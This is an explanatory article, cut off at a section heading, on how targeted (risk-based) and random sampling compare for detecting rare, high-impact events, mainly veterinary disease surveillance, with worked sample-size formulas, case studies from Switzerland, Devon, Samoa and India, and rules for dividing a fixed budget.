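# Targeted and Random Sampling for Detecting Rare, High-Impact Events on a Limited Budget

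## What a search for rare events tries to achieve

Targeted sampling and random sampling are two ways to choose which members of a population to examine when there isn't enough money or time to examine them all. The choice matters most when the search is for something rare and harmful to miss, such as an infected herd or a weapon in a suitcase. Random sampling gives every unit the same chance of being selected, while targeted sampling, which veterinarians call risk-based sampling, gives a higher chance to units that seem more likely to hold the event. *Concepts for risk-based surveillance in the field of veterinary medicine* (Stärk, Regula and colleagues, 2006) traces the phrase "targeted surveillance" to the testing programmes for mad cow disease. These programmes sorted cattle by age and by how they had died or come to slaughter, then concentrated on the groups where vets expected more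 disease.

If a cattle disease is present in 0.2% of farms, a country with 10,000 farms has 20 infected ones, and nobody knows which they are. Veterinary services routinely work with rates this low. In *Using scenario tree modelling for targeted herd sampling*, Blickenstorfer, Schwermer and colleagues (2011) planned Swiss surveys for two viral cattle diseases that had to detect infection in 0.2% of herds with 99% probability. In this example, the farm is the unit, infection is the event, and a blood or milk test detects it. Searches in other fields have the same three parts.

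| Field | Unit | Event | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal disease | a farm | infection in the herd | blood or milk test |
| Security screening | a passenger or a bag | a weapon | the scanner and its operator |
| Software testing | a test input | a failure of the program | a check on the output |
| AI evaluation | an answer, a conversation or a model run | harmful behaviour | a human or automated grader |

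The parallel is imperfect in one respect: a country has a fixed list of farms, each infected or not regardless of who picks the sample, while a tester can generate endless inputs to a program or a language model. The share of inputs that cause trouble therefore has a definite value only once someone has specified the process that produces them.

### Three aims

The simplest aim is to find at least one event if there are any. Finding one infected farm is enough to start tracing and movement bans, so vets can look where infection is most likely. IPPC's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2016), the standard for plant imports under the International Plant Protection Convention, accepts targeted sampling on the condition that the sole purpose is to find a pest.

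Estimating how often an event occurs requires a much larger sample than finding one case. If the sample targets suspicious farms, their infection rate will also overstate the national rate unless the analyst reweights the results. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (Stevenson, 2021) gives the example of a cattle disease with an expected prevalence of 15%, where a survey needs 545 animals to be 95% certain of landing within a fifth of the true value. At a prevalence of 0.2%, the same formula gives a sample of about 48,000 for the same relative precision in a very large population. Finding one infected farm at that rate, with 95% probability, takes a sample of about 1,500.

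The third aim is to support a claim that the event is absent or rarer than a stated rate. Whoever makes this claim bears the burden of proof. *Using Auxiliary Information to Improve Wildlife Disease Surveillance* therefore takes "disease is present at or above the threshold" as its null hypothesis, because declaring a diseased population disease-free is the serious mistake.

If every result in a survey of this third kind is negative, the vets may conclude, at the chosen level of confidence, that the rate is below the threshold. But one positive result does not allow them to conclude that the rate is above it, as *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross-border pathogens* points out. A true rate of 1 farm in 5,000, a tenth of the threshold, would still produce at least one infected farm in about 26% of surveys of 1,500 farms. Finding that farm rules out any claim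 that the infection is absent, but the rate may still be below 0.2%. A planner who wants to be able to claim a rate below 0.2% even after one positive has to decide beforehand to examine about 2,370 farms. The IPPC forbids inspectors to repeat a correctly applied sample in the hope of a different result.

The IPPC and Stärk et al. disagree about whether a targeted sample can support a claim of absence, but their positions mostly concern different practices. The IPPC holds that a targeted sample is biased and so permits no probabilistic statement about the whole lot. This applies to an inspector who samples the wet end of a timber load because nematodes prefer it, since the inspector has no selection probabilities to work with. Stärk et al. consider a planner who sorts the population into groups and draws at random within each. With a list of the units in each group, such as a list of farms,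 the planner can calculate every unit's chance of selection. The results then extend to the whole population, provided the difference in risk between the groups is known.

### The detection probability

Suppose the vets draw one farm at random. It is infected with probability p, the event rate. If it is infected, the test reveals the infection with probability Se, the test sensitivity. The visit therefore reveals an infection with probability p × Se, and reveals nothing with probability 1 − p × Se. Over n independent draws, the chance that every one of them reveals nothing is (1 − p × Se)^n. What remains is the chance that the search finds at least one infected farm:

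detection probability = 1 − (1 − p × Se)^n

The veterinary literature calls this quantity surveillance sensitivity. It belongs to the whole search, and test sensitivity belongs to a single examination, so a poor test can still give a good search if n is large. Turning the formula round gives the sample size:

n = ln(1 − detection probability) / ln(1 − p × Se)

For p = 0.2%, a perfect test and a 95% chance of detection, the required sample is −2.996 divided by −0.002002, or 1,497 farms after rounding up. A 99% chance takes 2,301. The IPPC's tables give the same two sample sizes for a pest present in 2% of units and an inspector who notices it one time in ten, because the formula uses only the product of rate and sensitivity, and 2% × 10% is 0.2%. For the same reason, a test that misses half the infected farms doubles the required sample.

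Nobody knows the true rate before the search, so the planner assumes a rate p, called the design prevalence, at which the search must succeed. The IPPC lists several grounds for choosing this rate, including the level of infestation that would be an unacceptable risk and the point beyond which more intensive inspection is impractical. For a contagious disease, the planner can also use biology, since an infection that has entered a population will usually spread to some minimum level. No similar argument applies to a lone smuggler or an isolated software fault.

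The 95% detection target is also a choice. In the farm example, the first 1,497 visits give a 95% chance of detection, and the next 804 add four percentage points. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* describes choosing the target that minimizes the cost of surveillance plus the probability of a miss times the damage a miss would do. By this method, the extra 804 visits are worthwhile if they cost less than 4% of the damage from an undetected outbreak, multiplied by the probability that infection is present. That can easily be true for high-impact events.

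*Bluetongue Disease Control in Northern Ireland During 2017 and 2018* shows the formula in use. The planners wanted a 95% chance of detecting bluetongue, an insect-borne virus, if 0.5% of cattle herds were infected, using a test with 95% sensitivity. The formula gives 630 herds, and their software gave 629. But European rules also required information on regions of 45 by 45 kilometres. Northern Ireland has about seven of these, which left some 90 sampled herds in each. Within a single region, the survey had a 95% chance of detecting the virus only if at least 3.5% of herds were infected. A survey's detection probability applies to the whole population sampled, and the chance of detecting the same prevalence in one part of it is much lower.

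The formula holds for an uneven population as long as the draws are random. According to the IPPC standard, inspectors who combine several commodities into one lot may be unable to draw statistical conclusions. Lane and colleagues call the standard unnecessarily restrictive, because a random sample spread over the parts of a mixed consignment in proportion to their size reaches its nominal detection probability for the consignment as a whole. The same reasoning applies to farms, since a farm drawn at random from the national list is infected with probability p whether the infected farms are scattered or all in one valley.

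Testing ten cows from one herd provides less information than testing one cow from each of ten herds, because herd-mates tend to share an infection. Stevenson corrects for this by multiplying the sample size by a design effect, 1 + (b − 1)ρ, where b is the number of animals sampled per herd and ρ measures how alike herd-mates are, from 0 to 1. With ten cows per herd and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 2.8. Using the farm as the sampling unit avoids the problem at the national level, but Se must then account for the chance of missing infection within a herd.

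### Small populations

The formula treats the draws as if each farm went back into the pool after its visit. Vets do not visit the same farm twice, and every clean farm they cross off makes the next one slightly likelier to be infected. With D infected farms among N and a perfect test, the chance of missing all of them is a product of n shrinking fractions:

(N − D)/N × (N − D − 1)/(N − 1) × … 

This is the hypergeometric distribution, and its effect on the sample size is called the finite-population correction. At a design prevalence of 0.2%, a 95% chance of detection requires the following sample sizes.

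| Farms in the country | Infected farms | Farms to examine |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 475 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 777 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 1,390 |
| Very many | 0.2% of them | 1,497 |

The IPPC applies the correction once the sample exceeds 5% of the lot. Below that share, the number of units to examine hardly changes as the lot grows, so a fixed percentage is a poor rule for choosing a sample. In the standard's example, where a pest is present in 10% of units, a 2% sample has a 10% chance of detecting it in a lot of 50 units, an 88% chance in a lot of 1,000 and a 99.8% chance in a lot of 3,000.

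When there is exactly one event, as in the first row of the table, a random sample with a perfect test finds it with probability n/N, so a 95% chance of finding it requires examining 95% of the population. Random sampling on any realistic budget is therefore very unlikely to find one armed passenger among a million. A design prevalence stated as a percentage can hide this problem. With a million passengers, 0.2% is 2,000 people, and a search that reliably finds at least one of 2,000 offenders may have almost no chance of finding a single offender acting alone.

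### The rule of three

After a search finishes without finding an event, the detection formula can also be used to calculate the highest event rate that remains plausible. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive this limit for small drug trials. If the true rate is π, the chance of seeing no event in n patients is (1 − π)^n. Setting this equal to α, the accepted risk of error, and solving for π gives the upper confidence limit, 1 − α^(1/n).

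For α = 5% and n above about 30, this is very nearly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996. This approximation is called the rule of three. If n draws contain no event, the 95% upper limit is about 3/n. For the 1,497 farms, the limit is 3/1,497, or 0.2%. For 99% confidence the numerator is 4.6. If the test is imperfect, with sensitivity Se, the 95% limit rises to 3/(n × Se).

Small samples give little information about how often an event happens. Carter and Woolson give the example of cisplatin, a cancer drug that can leave up to 31% of patients with permanent hearing loss. If seven patients receive a protective treatment alongside the drug and all seven keep their hearing, their doctors can say with 90% confidence only that the rate of hearing loss with the treatment is below 28%, which is not much lower than 31%.

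The rule of three gives an upper limit on an event's rate, but people sometimes mistake it for an estimate. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance on drug safety uses the rule to assign a frequency to side effects discovered only after a drug went on sale, which can make them look more common than they are. With 3,000 trial patients and no cases, the rule yields 1 in 1,000, even if the true rate is 1 in 100,000. If the search was not thorough, the rule can instead make events look rarer than they are. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking of any report of zero events how thoroughly the investigators looked, and how many patients they followed for how long. The rule accounts for the number of patients, but it assumes a test sensitivity of 1, meaning that the search would have detected every event.

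### False positives

So far we have assumed that every positive is real. Specificity is the chance that a unit without the event tests negative, and the false-positive rate is one minus specificity. When events are rare, even a tiny false-positive rate can produce far more false positives than true ones.

Suppose 1 bag in 10,000 holds a weapon, and a scanner has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Among a million bags, 100 hold weapons, and the scanner flags 90 of them. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,900 harmless bags, or about 1,000, so only about 1 flag in 12 is real. A scanner that never missed a weapon would barely improve this, to 1 in 11. Lowering the false-positive rate would help more, but it would have to fall to 0.009% before half the flags were real. The rate of events matters just as much. If 1 bag in 500 held a weapon, almost two-thirds of the original scanner's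 flags would be real.

Veterinary surveillance also has to deal with false positives. In a country with no infection at all, 1,497 tests with a false-positive rate of 0.1% will produce at least one positive 78% of the time. Most planning formulas nonetheless set specificity to 1 (no false positives). The sample-size calculator on Ausvet's *Simple risk-based surveillance* page does this on the assumption that investigators follow up every positive until they confirm it or rule it out. In Norway in 2002, a bulk milk sample from one herd tested positive for enzootic bovine leukosis, a viral cattle disease, and so did the blood of one cow in the herd. After extensive follow-up, investigators attributed both results to false reactions (Norwegian Veterinary Institute, 2025).

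Follow-up scans remove false flags but also miss some of the weapons already detected. If a second scan has the same error rates as the first and errs independently, the 1,000 false flags fall to one, but the 90 detected weapons fall to 81. The search as a whole then has a sensitivity of 81%, which is the figure to use for Se. Independence is also an optimistic assumption, because whatever caused an error in the first scan may well cause the same error in the second.

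Where follow-up is impossible, the planner can allow for some false positives in advance. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints* does this for pork tapeworm. To be 99% confident that prevalence is below 1% after testing 500 subjects, a programme may find at most 14 positives with the test for people and at most 7 with the more specific test for pigs. This method depends on knowing each test's specificity. If the planner underestimates it, the allowance is too large, and true infections are counted as false positives.

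### What a null result means

In 2025 every milk and blood sample in Norway's leukosis programme tested negative, according to the Norwegian Veterinary Institute's *Enzootic bovine leukosis (EBL) in cattle*. The strength of such evidence depends on which infection rate the search is meant to rule out. Suppose 1,497 farms drawn at random from a very large population all test negative, with a perfect test. If 1% of farms were infected, the search would almost certainly have found at least one. The chance of finding one would be 95% at a rate of 0.2%, 78% at 0.1%, and only 14% at 0.01%. The negative result is therefore strong evidence against a rate of 1% but almost no evidence against a rate of 0.01%. A report that a search found nothing means little unless it also gives the design prevalence, which is the rate the search was designed to detect, and the probability of detection at that rate.

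Nor does a 95% detection probability make it 95% probable that the country is free of disease. The first is the chance of a find if infection is present at the design prevalence. The second is the chance that infection is absent, given that there was no find, and it needs a prior: the probability q, before the search, that infection was present. By Bayes' theorem, and counting only two possibilities, no infection or infection at the design prevalence,

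probability of absence = (1 − q) / (1 − q + q × (1 − detection probability))

If infection was 50% likely before a survey with a 95% detection probability, a null result raises the probability of absence to 95.2%. People probably confuse the two numbers because they are so close here. If infection was 90% likely beforehand, the same null result gives only a 69% probability of absence. If it was 5% likely, the result is 99.7%, but the probability of absence was already 95% before the survey.

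Fanelli and colleagues modelled leukosis surveillance in Slovenia at a design prevalence of 0.2% and found an average detection probability of 50.5%, but a probability of freedom of 81.6%. With a prior probability of freedom of 50%, a single search of that sensitivity that found nothing would raise the probability to 67%. Reaching 81.6% in one search requires a prior of about 69%. Such a prior may be reasonable, for instance after years of negative surveys. But where an infection has seldom or never entered a country, there are hardly any past cases from which to estimate the chance that it has done so now, so the prior is largely a matter of judgement.

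## How much a known risk factor reduces the sample

A random search needs 1,497 visits for a 95% chance of finding an infection present in 0.2% of farms. If vets know which farms are more likely to be infected, they can achieve the same chance with fewer visits. The reduction depends on how much riskier those farms are and what share of all farms they make up.

### A single risk factor

Suppose that a share h of farms regularly buys cattle from other herds, and that these farms are R times as likely to be infected as the rest. R is the relative risk. If the infection rate is r among the rest, it is R × r among the farms that buy cattle, and the average over the whole country is

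p = h × R × r + (1 − h) × r = r × (Rh + 1 − h)

The planner has already chosen p, the design prevalence, so this equation fixes r. Dividing each group's rate by p gives its adjusted risk, the event rate in the group relative to the population average:

adjusted risk of low-risk farms = 1 / (Rh + 1 − h)

adjusted risk of high-risk farms = R / (Rh + 1 − h)

The adjusted risks always average 1 across the population, so a higher relative risk moves some of the planner's assumed infected farms from the low-risk group to the high-risk group without changing their total number.

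If h = 10% and R = 5, the denominator is 1.4 and the adjusted risks are 0.71 and 3.57. A design prevalence of 0.2% then becomes 0.14% among low-risk farms and 0.71% among high-risk ones. In a country with 10,000 farms and 20 infections, about 7 of the infections are on the 1,000 high-risk farms. With the higher rate, the sample-size formula gives −2.996 / −0.00717, or 418 farms. Visiting 418 high-risk farms therefore gives the same 95% detection probability as visiting 1,497 random ones. For a 99% detection probability, the numbers are 643 and 2,301. The ratio is about 3.6 in both cases.

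The gain is 3.6 rather than 5 because one in ten visits in a random sample is also to a high-risk farm. A planner who divided 1,497 by the relative risk would visit 300 high-risk farms and have an 88% chance of detection, not 95%.

The adjusted risk of the high-risk group equals the group's share of all infections divided by its share of all farms. In the example, 10% of farms have 36% of infections, so the adjusted risk is 36/10 = 3.6. Since no group can have more than 100% of infections, the gain cannot exceed 1/h, however large the relative risk. It also cannot exceed R.

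| Share of farms at high risk | R = 2 | R = 5 | R = 20 | R = 100 | Ceiling (1/h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0 | 4.8 | 16.8 | 50.3 | 100 |
| 10% | 1.8 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

If a risk factor applies to half the farms, targeting those farms can at most halve the sample, and a relative risk of 5 is enough to get most of that reduction. Research into whether the relative risk is 20 or 100 would hardly change the plan. If the factor applies to only 1% of farms, the same research could cut the sample by two-thirds, should the relative risk turn out to be 100 instead of 20.

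The table favours small groups, but small groups run out. In the country with 10,000 farms, a high-risk group of 1% has only 100 members. With R = 5, visiting all of them gives a detection probability of 62%. To reach 95%, the vets must then visit another 1,055 low-risk farms, each slightly less likely to be infected than a farm drawn at random. The total is 1,155, so the gain over 1,497 random visits is 1.3 instead of the 4.8 in the table. (These figures leave out the finite-population correction.)

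Planners also need to know whether a relative risk compares whole areas or individual farms. Cameron, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Quantification of the sensitivity of early detection surveillance*, imagine a country with 20 farms in a narrow border zone and 1,000 farms elsewhere, in which bluetongue is ten times as likely to arrive in the border zone. Monitoring five herds in each area would detect the first infected farm 22% of the time, against 0.93% for ten herds chosen at random. The gain is 23-fold, despite a relative risk of only 10, because the tenfold risk applies to the zone as a whole, making each border farm 500 times as likely as a farm elsewhere to be the first infected. If each border farm were only ten times as likely, monitoring the same ten herds would detect the first infection 4.4% of the time, and the gain would be less than fivefold.

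### Scenario trees

Real surveillance must account for several risk factors at once, and several people may have to act before an infection is confirmed. The standard tool is the scenario tree, which Martin, Cameron and Greiner introduced in *Demonstrating freedom from disease using multiple complex data sources* (2007). Each tree represents the surveillance of a single farm. Category nodes sort the farm into a risk group. An infection node then gives its probability of infection, the design prevalence multiplied by the group's adjusted risk. Detection nodes represent the steps needed to detect the infection.

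The planner multiplies the probabilities along each path and adds the products for the paths that end in a detection. In the example above, with a perfect test, the sum for a random survey is 10% × 0.714% + 90% × 0.143%, or 0.2%. In a targeted survey, every farm is on the high-risk branch, so the sum is 0.714%. The sum is the probability that one visit detects an infection, and it replaces p × Se in the detection formula.

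Detection nodes matter most when nobody is sampling and the authorities rely on farmers to report sick animals. Cameron and colleagues asked vets from Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia how likely each step is for foot-and-mouth disease. An infected animal shows signs 95% of the time, the farmer notices them 95% of the time, and the farmer then calls a vet 70% of the time. The vet always sends a sample, the laboratory always tests it, and the test is positive 99% of the time. Multiplying these probabilities gives a sensitivity of 62.5%. A perfect laboratory test would raise this only to 63%, while persuading every farmer to call would raise it to 89%. The figures are the vets' general impressions, but the calculation suggests that extra money would do most good if spent on getting farmers to call.

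A country may have several such components, such as a blood survey, farmers' reports and slaughterhouse inspection. If they miss infections independently, the chance that all of them miss is the product of their separate chances of missing:

overall detection probability = 1 − (1 − DP₁) × (1 − DP₂) × …

where DP₁, DP₂ and so on are the detection probabilities of the components. Two components with a detection probability of 90% each miss together 10% × 10% = 1% of the time, so together they reach 99%. The same rule combines risk groups within one survey.

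The assumption that the two surveys are independent is as doubtful here as it was for two scans of the same bag. In the worst case, the second survey finds only what the first already found, and the overall detection probability stays at 90%. Martin and colleagues therefore correct for dependence between components and between the animals or herds within one component.

### Rules that set a target instead of a method

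A smaller targeted sample is of little use to a country if its trading partners insist on a random one. Much animal-health law has set input-based standards, which prescribe which tests a country must use, on which animals and how often. *Defining output-based standards to achieve and maintain tuberculosis freedom in farmed deer* (More, Cameron and colleagues, 2009) described the European Union's rules for cattle as input-based and proposed a different approach for deer, which the rules did not cover.

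An output-based standard prescribes a result and lets the country decide how to achieve it. The MATRIX project (2022), a European effort to apply such standards to food safety, gives as examples a required detection probability or a required confidence that a disease is absent. Under such a standard, sampling 418 high-risk farms counts as much as sampling 1,497 random ones. International guidelines for foot-and-mouth disease also moved toward this approach. They once required vets to choose farms at random within a surveillance zone, but later allowed other designs that adequately support the claim that the disease is absent.

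This freedom gives a regulator more to check. Verifying that a country tested 1,497 randomly chosen farms is simple, but to verify that 418 farms were enough, the regulator has to examine the evidence for the relative risk, the size of the high-risk group and how the country assigned farms to it. Two countries can report the same detection probability even if one counted farms and the other relied on expert opinion. In *A framework for the design, implementation, and evaluation of output-based surveillance systems*, Rivers, Kochanowski and colleagues (2023) warn that output-based systems depend heavily on choosing surveillance methods that suit the disease. Stärk and colleagues argued in 2006 that risk-based surveillance could become established only with international agreement on its methods and on how to interpret its results.

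### The Swiss cattle surveys

Blickenstorfer and colleagues applied these ideas when planning surveys of Swiss cattle farms. Switzerland had been free since 1994 of both infectious bovine rhinotracheitis (IBR), a herpesvirus infection, and enzootic bovine leukosis. It had to prove this every year, with a 99% chance of detecting either disease if it was present in 0.2% of herds. The planners had a national database of all 52,176 cattle farms and could look up which risk factors applied to each one.

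The planners chose five risk factors for IBR: contact with other herds at shows or on summer pastures, above-average purchases of cattle, a location near the border, many neighbouring farms, and imported cattle. They used three for leukosis: purchases, imports and shared summer pasture. Switzerland had almost no cases from which to estimate the relative risks, so the planners sent a questionnaire to 15 experts, who gave a minimum, most likely and maximum value for each factor. The experts then saw the group's median answers and could revise their own. The final medians for four of the IBR factors were 2 (minimum), 4 (most likely) and 6 (maximum). The leukosis factors were mostly weaker, with most likely values of 2 for purchases and 1.5 for summer pasture.

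Five yes-or-no factors divide the farms into 32 groups. If the factors act independently, their relative risks multiply, so a farm with all five IBR factors is 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 2 = 512 times as likely to be infected as a farm with none. According to the model, a sample of 21 to 58 such farms would have met the 99% target by itself, but Switzerland had only one. For leukosis, the sample would have needed 208 to 486 farms with all three factors, but Switzerland had only 40.

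The planners therefore combined two samples. A random sample of 1,158 farms gave a 90% chance of detecting IBR. The targeted sample also needed a 90% chance, because two independent samples that each have a 90% chance of detection have a 99% chance together. To fill the targeted sample, they worked down from the riskiest group: the one farm with all five factors, two farms with every factor except many neighbours, and 80 of the 125 farms with every factor except imports. To allow for disagreement among the experts, they ran the model 1,000 times with relative risks drawn from the experts' ranges, and made the targeted sample large enough to reach a 90% chance of detection in about 95% of the runs.

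| | IBR | Leukosis |
|---|---|---|
| Farms, random survey only | 2,259 | 2,243 |
| Farms, combined survey | 1,241 | 1,750 |
| of which random | 1,158 | 1,150 |
| of which targeted | 83 | 600 |
| Blood samples, random survey only | 45,180 | 44,860 |
| Blood samples, combined survey | 25,650 | 41,160 |
| Total cost, random survey only | €964,800 | €955,900 |
| Total cost, combined survey | €580,600 | €880,100 |

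For IBR, 83 targeted farms replaced about 1,100 random ones, while leukosis required 600 targeted farms to replace about the same number. The difference comes from the groups the farms were drawn from. Most of the 83 IBR farms had four risk factors and, using the experts' most likely values, 128 times the risk of a farm with none. Of the 600 leukosis farms, 500 came from a group with only three times the risk of a farm with none. That group contained 10,439 farms, a fifth of all Swiss farms, so targeting it could not have reduced the sample more than fivefold, however high its relative risk.

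The combined survey cost 40% less for IBR but only 8% less for leukosis, although the leukosis survey needed 22% fewer farms. High-risk farms tend to be large, and Swiss rules require a test of every animal over two years old. The planners budgeted for 30 animals on a targeted farm and 20 on a random one, so each targeted visit cost more. Keeping the list of risk factors up to date added about €3,000 a year, which is small compared with the cost of either survey.

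About 93% of the farms in the combined IBR survey were still chosen at random. Blickenstorfer and colleagues kept this share large partly to cover the whole country, since high-risk farms may cluster in a few regions, and partly in case the experts were completely wrong about the risk factors. Even then, the random farms alone would have provided a 90% detection probability, so only the increase from 90% to 99% depends on expert judgement.

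That judgement is hard to check. The planners did not model dependence between the risk factors, and multiplying relative risks can count the same danger twice, for example if farms near the border are riskier mainly because they buy more cattle. The planners tested their factors against a 2009 IBR outbreak in the canton of Jura and found that all three infected farms had at least one. This is weak evidence, because 60% of all Swiss farms had at least one, and three farms picked at random would all have had one about 22% of the time. One of the three had four factors, which is stronger evidence because fewer than 1 Swiss farm in 200 had that many. But one farm is too little evidence to tell whether the relative risk was 4 or 2. Switzerland still monitors its freedom from both diseases every year, according to the federal veterinary office's *Supplement to the Report on Animal Disease Surveillance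 and Early Detection 2024*.

### A separate risk for every farm

A planner with enough data can estimate each farm's probability of infection and visit the highest-risk farms first, rather than sorting farms into groups. *Risk-Targeted Selection of Agricultural Holdings for Post-Epidemic Surveillance* (Handel, Bronsvoort and colleagues, 2011) calculates how much this would have reduced the sample in the English county of Devon after the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic. The authorities had identified 172 infected premises during the epidemic and then needed to know whether they had missed any infected sheep farms.

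A farm was a hidden case if the virus had reached it and nobody had noticed. To estimate the chance of infection, Handel and colleagues used an existing model of how the disease spread, based on each farm's distance from infected premises and its numbers of cattle and sheep. They also estimated how the chance of discovery depended on whether a farm kept cattle and whether it lay within 3 km of infected premises. Farms near an outbreak were more likely to be infected, but their infections were also more likely to be discovered. In the model, the higher risk of infection outweighed the higher chance of discovery, so nearby farms were the most likely hidden cases.

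With a test sensitivity of 95% per farm, random sampling needed 945 farms on average for a 95% detection probability, and sampling in order of risk needed 184. At 50 farms a day, that is less than 4 days' work instead of 19. The random sample was already partly targeted, because it came only from farms within 10 km of infected premises. Restricting it to farms within 3 km would have reduced the number of farms needed by a factor of about 1.8, since these made up 41% of the farms in the zone and held 72% of the expected hidden cases. Ranking farms individually reduced it by a factor of 5.1, because risk also varied greatly among farms at similar distances.

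The figure of 184 assumes that the model's estimated probability of infection is correct for every farm. To test how much this matters, Handel and colleagues shuffled the estimates for some of the farms and left the others correct. Targeting still did better than random sampling when only 20% of the farms kept their correct estimates. But the researchers warned that a model whose predictions were close to random could do worse than random sampling within the 10 km zone. Vets following such a model would go all over the county, including to the 1,330 sheep farms outside the zone, which held only about 3% of the expected hidden cases.

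The model can also rank the farms correctly but exaggerate the differences in risk between them. The vets then visit the right 184 farms, but their chance of detection is lower than the 95% they believe it to be.

### Gains observed in the field

The Swiss and Devon savings were calculated by modelling the sample sizes needed under assumed risks. No one ran the two kinds of survey side by side to compare what they found. Such a comparison is hardly possible when a disease is absent or nearly so, because both surveys would usually find nothing. Field comparisons therefore tend to come from places where the disease is still common.

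*Reactive case detection can improve the efficiency of lymphatic filariasis surveillance* (Mayfield, Sartorius and colleagues, 2025) reports one of these, carried out in Samoa in 2023. Lymphatic filariasis is a worm infection spread by mosquitoes, and the local mosquito species flies only about 150 metres. The researchers worked in six areas where a 2019 survey had found between 3% and 17% of people positive for worm antigen. In each area they tested the residents of at least 15 randomly selected households. They also went back to 20 households where someone had tested positive in 2019 and tested the residents of up to eight households within 200 metres of each, starting with the nearest. They left the original 20 households out of the comparison.

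In the random sample, 39 of 494 people (7.9%) were antigen-positive, compared with 57 of 400 (14.3%) in the targeted sample. Targeted sampling found 1.8 times as many cases per person tested, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 2.5. The ratio was also 1.8 for people with worm larvae in their blood.

The real advantage may have been smaller or less certain. After the researchers adjusted for age, sex and sampling design, prevalence was 17.0% in the targeted sample and 11.9% in the random one, a ratio of 1.4, and the difference was not statistically significant. The interval around 1.8 is also too narrow because it was calculated as if cases were independent, but infections in Samoa cluster within households. Targeting would have brought almost no gain for finding infected households, since 39% of the targeted households had at least one antigen-positive resident, compared with 36% of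 the random ones.

On the other hand, targeting was probably harder in the study than it would be in a routine programme. The list of known cases was several years old, and only 11 of the 20 original households still had a confirmed positive resident. A programme that tested neighbours soon after finding a case might do better.

The gain also varied with prevalence. It was 2.4 in medium-prevalence areas and 1.5 in high-prevalence areas, and there was no significant gain in low-prevalence areas. The ceiling of 1/h may explain the result in high-prevalence areas. When many households are infected, most homes are close to one of them, so the high-risk group includes much of the village and a random sample consists largely of the same homes. In the low-prevalence areas, the targeted sample had only 97 people from around four households, which was too small to show whether targeting fails at low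 prevalence, the situation that matters most for rare events.

Mayfield and colleagues compared the numbers of people tested but did not report costs. *Mini-TAS as a confirmatory mapping tool for remapping areas*, a field report on the same disease from Balangir district in India, does report them. A blood sample cost 41 rupees when the survey teams chose the sites deliberately and 93 rupees in a random community survey. Most of the difference was transport, which cost 43,750 rupees for 3,453 deliberate samples and 157,500 rupees for 2,677 random ones. In such a setting, targeting reduces both the cost of each test and the number of tests. But a search around known cases can begin only after someone has found them, and the Samoan researchers had their 20 starting points because an earlier survey had covered 35 areas.

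## Dividing a fixed budget among groups

In Switzerland a targeted farm cost more to test than a randomly chosen one, while in Balangir a deliberately chosen site cost less to reach. A planner with a fixed budget therefore needs to know where the risk is highest and to compare what each examination would probably find with what it would cost.

### Ranking by probability per cost

Take the case where vets examine each farm at most once. Dividing a visit's chance of finding an infection, p × Se, by its cost, c, gives the probability of a find per euro, where p is now the risk of that particular farm:

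p × Se / c

The planner ranks all farms by this ratio and visits them in order until the money runs out. The table uses the infection rates from the earlier example, 0.71% on high-risk farms and 0.14% on the rest, and the costs are invented. Testing a beef farm requires blood samples from many animals, but vets can test a dairy farm with one cheap sample from the milk tank.

| Farm | Chance of infection | Test sensitivity | Cost of visit | Infected farms found per €100,000 |
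|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk dairy farm | 0.14% | 60% | €50 | 1.7 |
| High-risk beef farm | 0.71% | 100% | €600 | 1.2 |
| Low-risk beef farm | 0.14% | 100% | €400 | 0.4 |

The budget goes to the dairy farms first because the milk test costs a twelfth as much as the blood tests. This lower cost more than makes up for the milk test missing 40% of infections and for each dairy farm being only a fifth as likely to be infected as a high-risk beef farm.

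The rule can go wrong when one examination uses a large part of the budget. With €1,000 to spend, a €600 visit with a 7% chance of finding an infected farm ranks above two €500 visits with a 5% chance each. But the €600 visit leaves €400, too little for another visit. The two €500 visits would find 0.10 infected farms on average, instead of 0.07. With a budget for thousands of visits, such a remainder hardly matters.

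### Harm found and the chance of finding anything

The ranking so far treats all infected farms as equally important. To account for differences in harm, the planner multiplies each farm's ratio by the harm that an undetected infection there would do. Suppose a cattle dealer's farm has a 0.2% chance of infection and would infect 50 other farms before anyone noticed, while a remote farm has a 1% chance and would infect two. If both visits cost the same and the test is perfect, visiting the dealer prevents 0.1 infections on average and visiting the remote farm prevents 0.02. The dealer now ranks first, even though that visit is only a fifth as likely to find an infection. A tenfold error in the estimated harm changes a farm's ratio as much as a tenfold error in its estimated chance of infection, so the ranking is reliable only if the harm estimates are.

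A plan that finds the most harm on average may have a poor chance of finding any. In a hypothetical case, ten farms buy feed from one supplier, and there is a 10% chance that the supplier has infected all ten and a 90% chance that it has infected none. Ten other farms each have an independent 5% chance of infection. The vets can make ten visits, the test is perfect, and every infection does the same harm.

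| Farms visited | Infected farms found on average | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| All ten linked farms | 1.0 | 10% |
| All ten unconnected farms | 0.5 | 40% |
| One linked farm and nine unconnected ones | 0.55 | 43% |

After a visit to one of the ten linked farms, visiting the other nine does not raise the chance of finding at least one infected farm, because they are infected only if the first one is. Those visits still add to the number of infected farms found. When infections are independent and each is unlikely, the two aims barely conflict, and ranking by p × Se / c serves both.

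The right aim depends on what happens after a detection. If finding one infected farm leads to tracing that uncovers the rest, vets should maximize the chance of finding at least one. Finding a weapon in one passenger's bag doesn't help find a weapon in another's, so the total harm found is the better measure for passenger screening.

Another reason to spread tests across groups is that risk can vary by place and season. Investors use portfolio theory to balance risk across their holdings. *Risk-based surveillance in animal health* (Prattley, 2009) used it to divide tests among regions and periods in surveillance for foreign diseases that cause abortion in New Zealand's sheep and goats. This method was more likely to detect disease than proportional allocation, which usually gives each group a share of the tests that matches its size. However, any method with good information about risk should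 do better than proportional allocation.

### Searching the same place more than once

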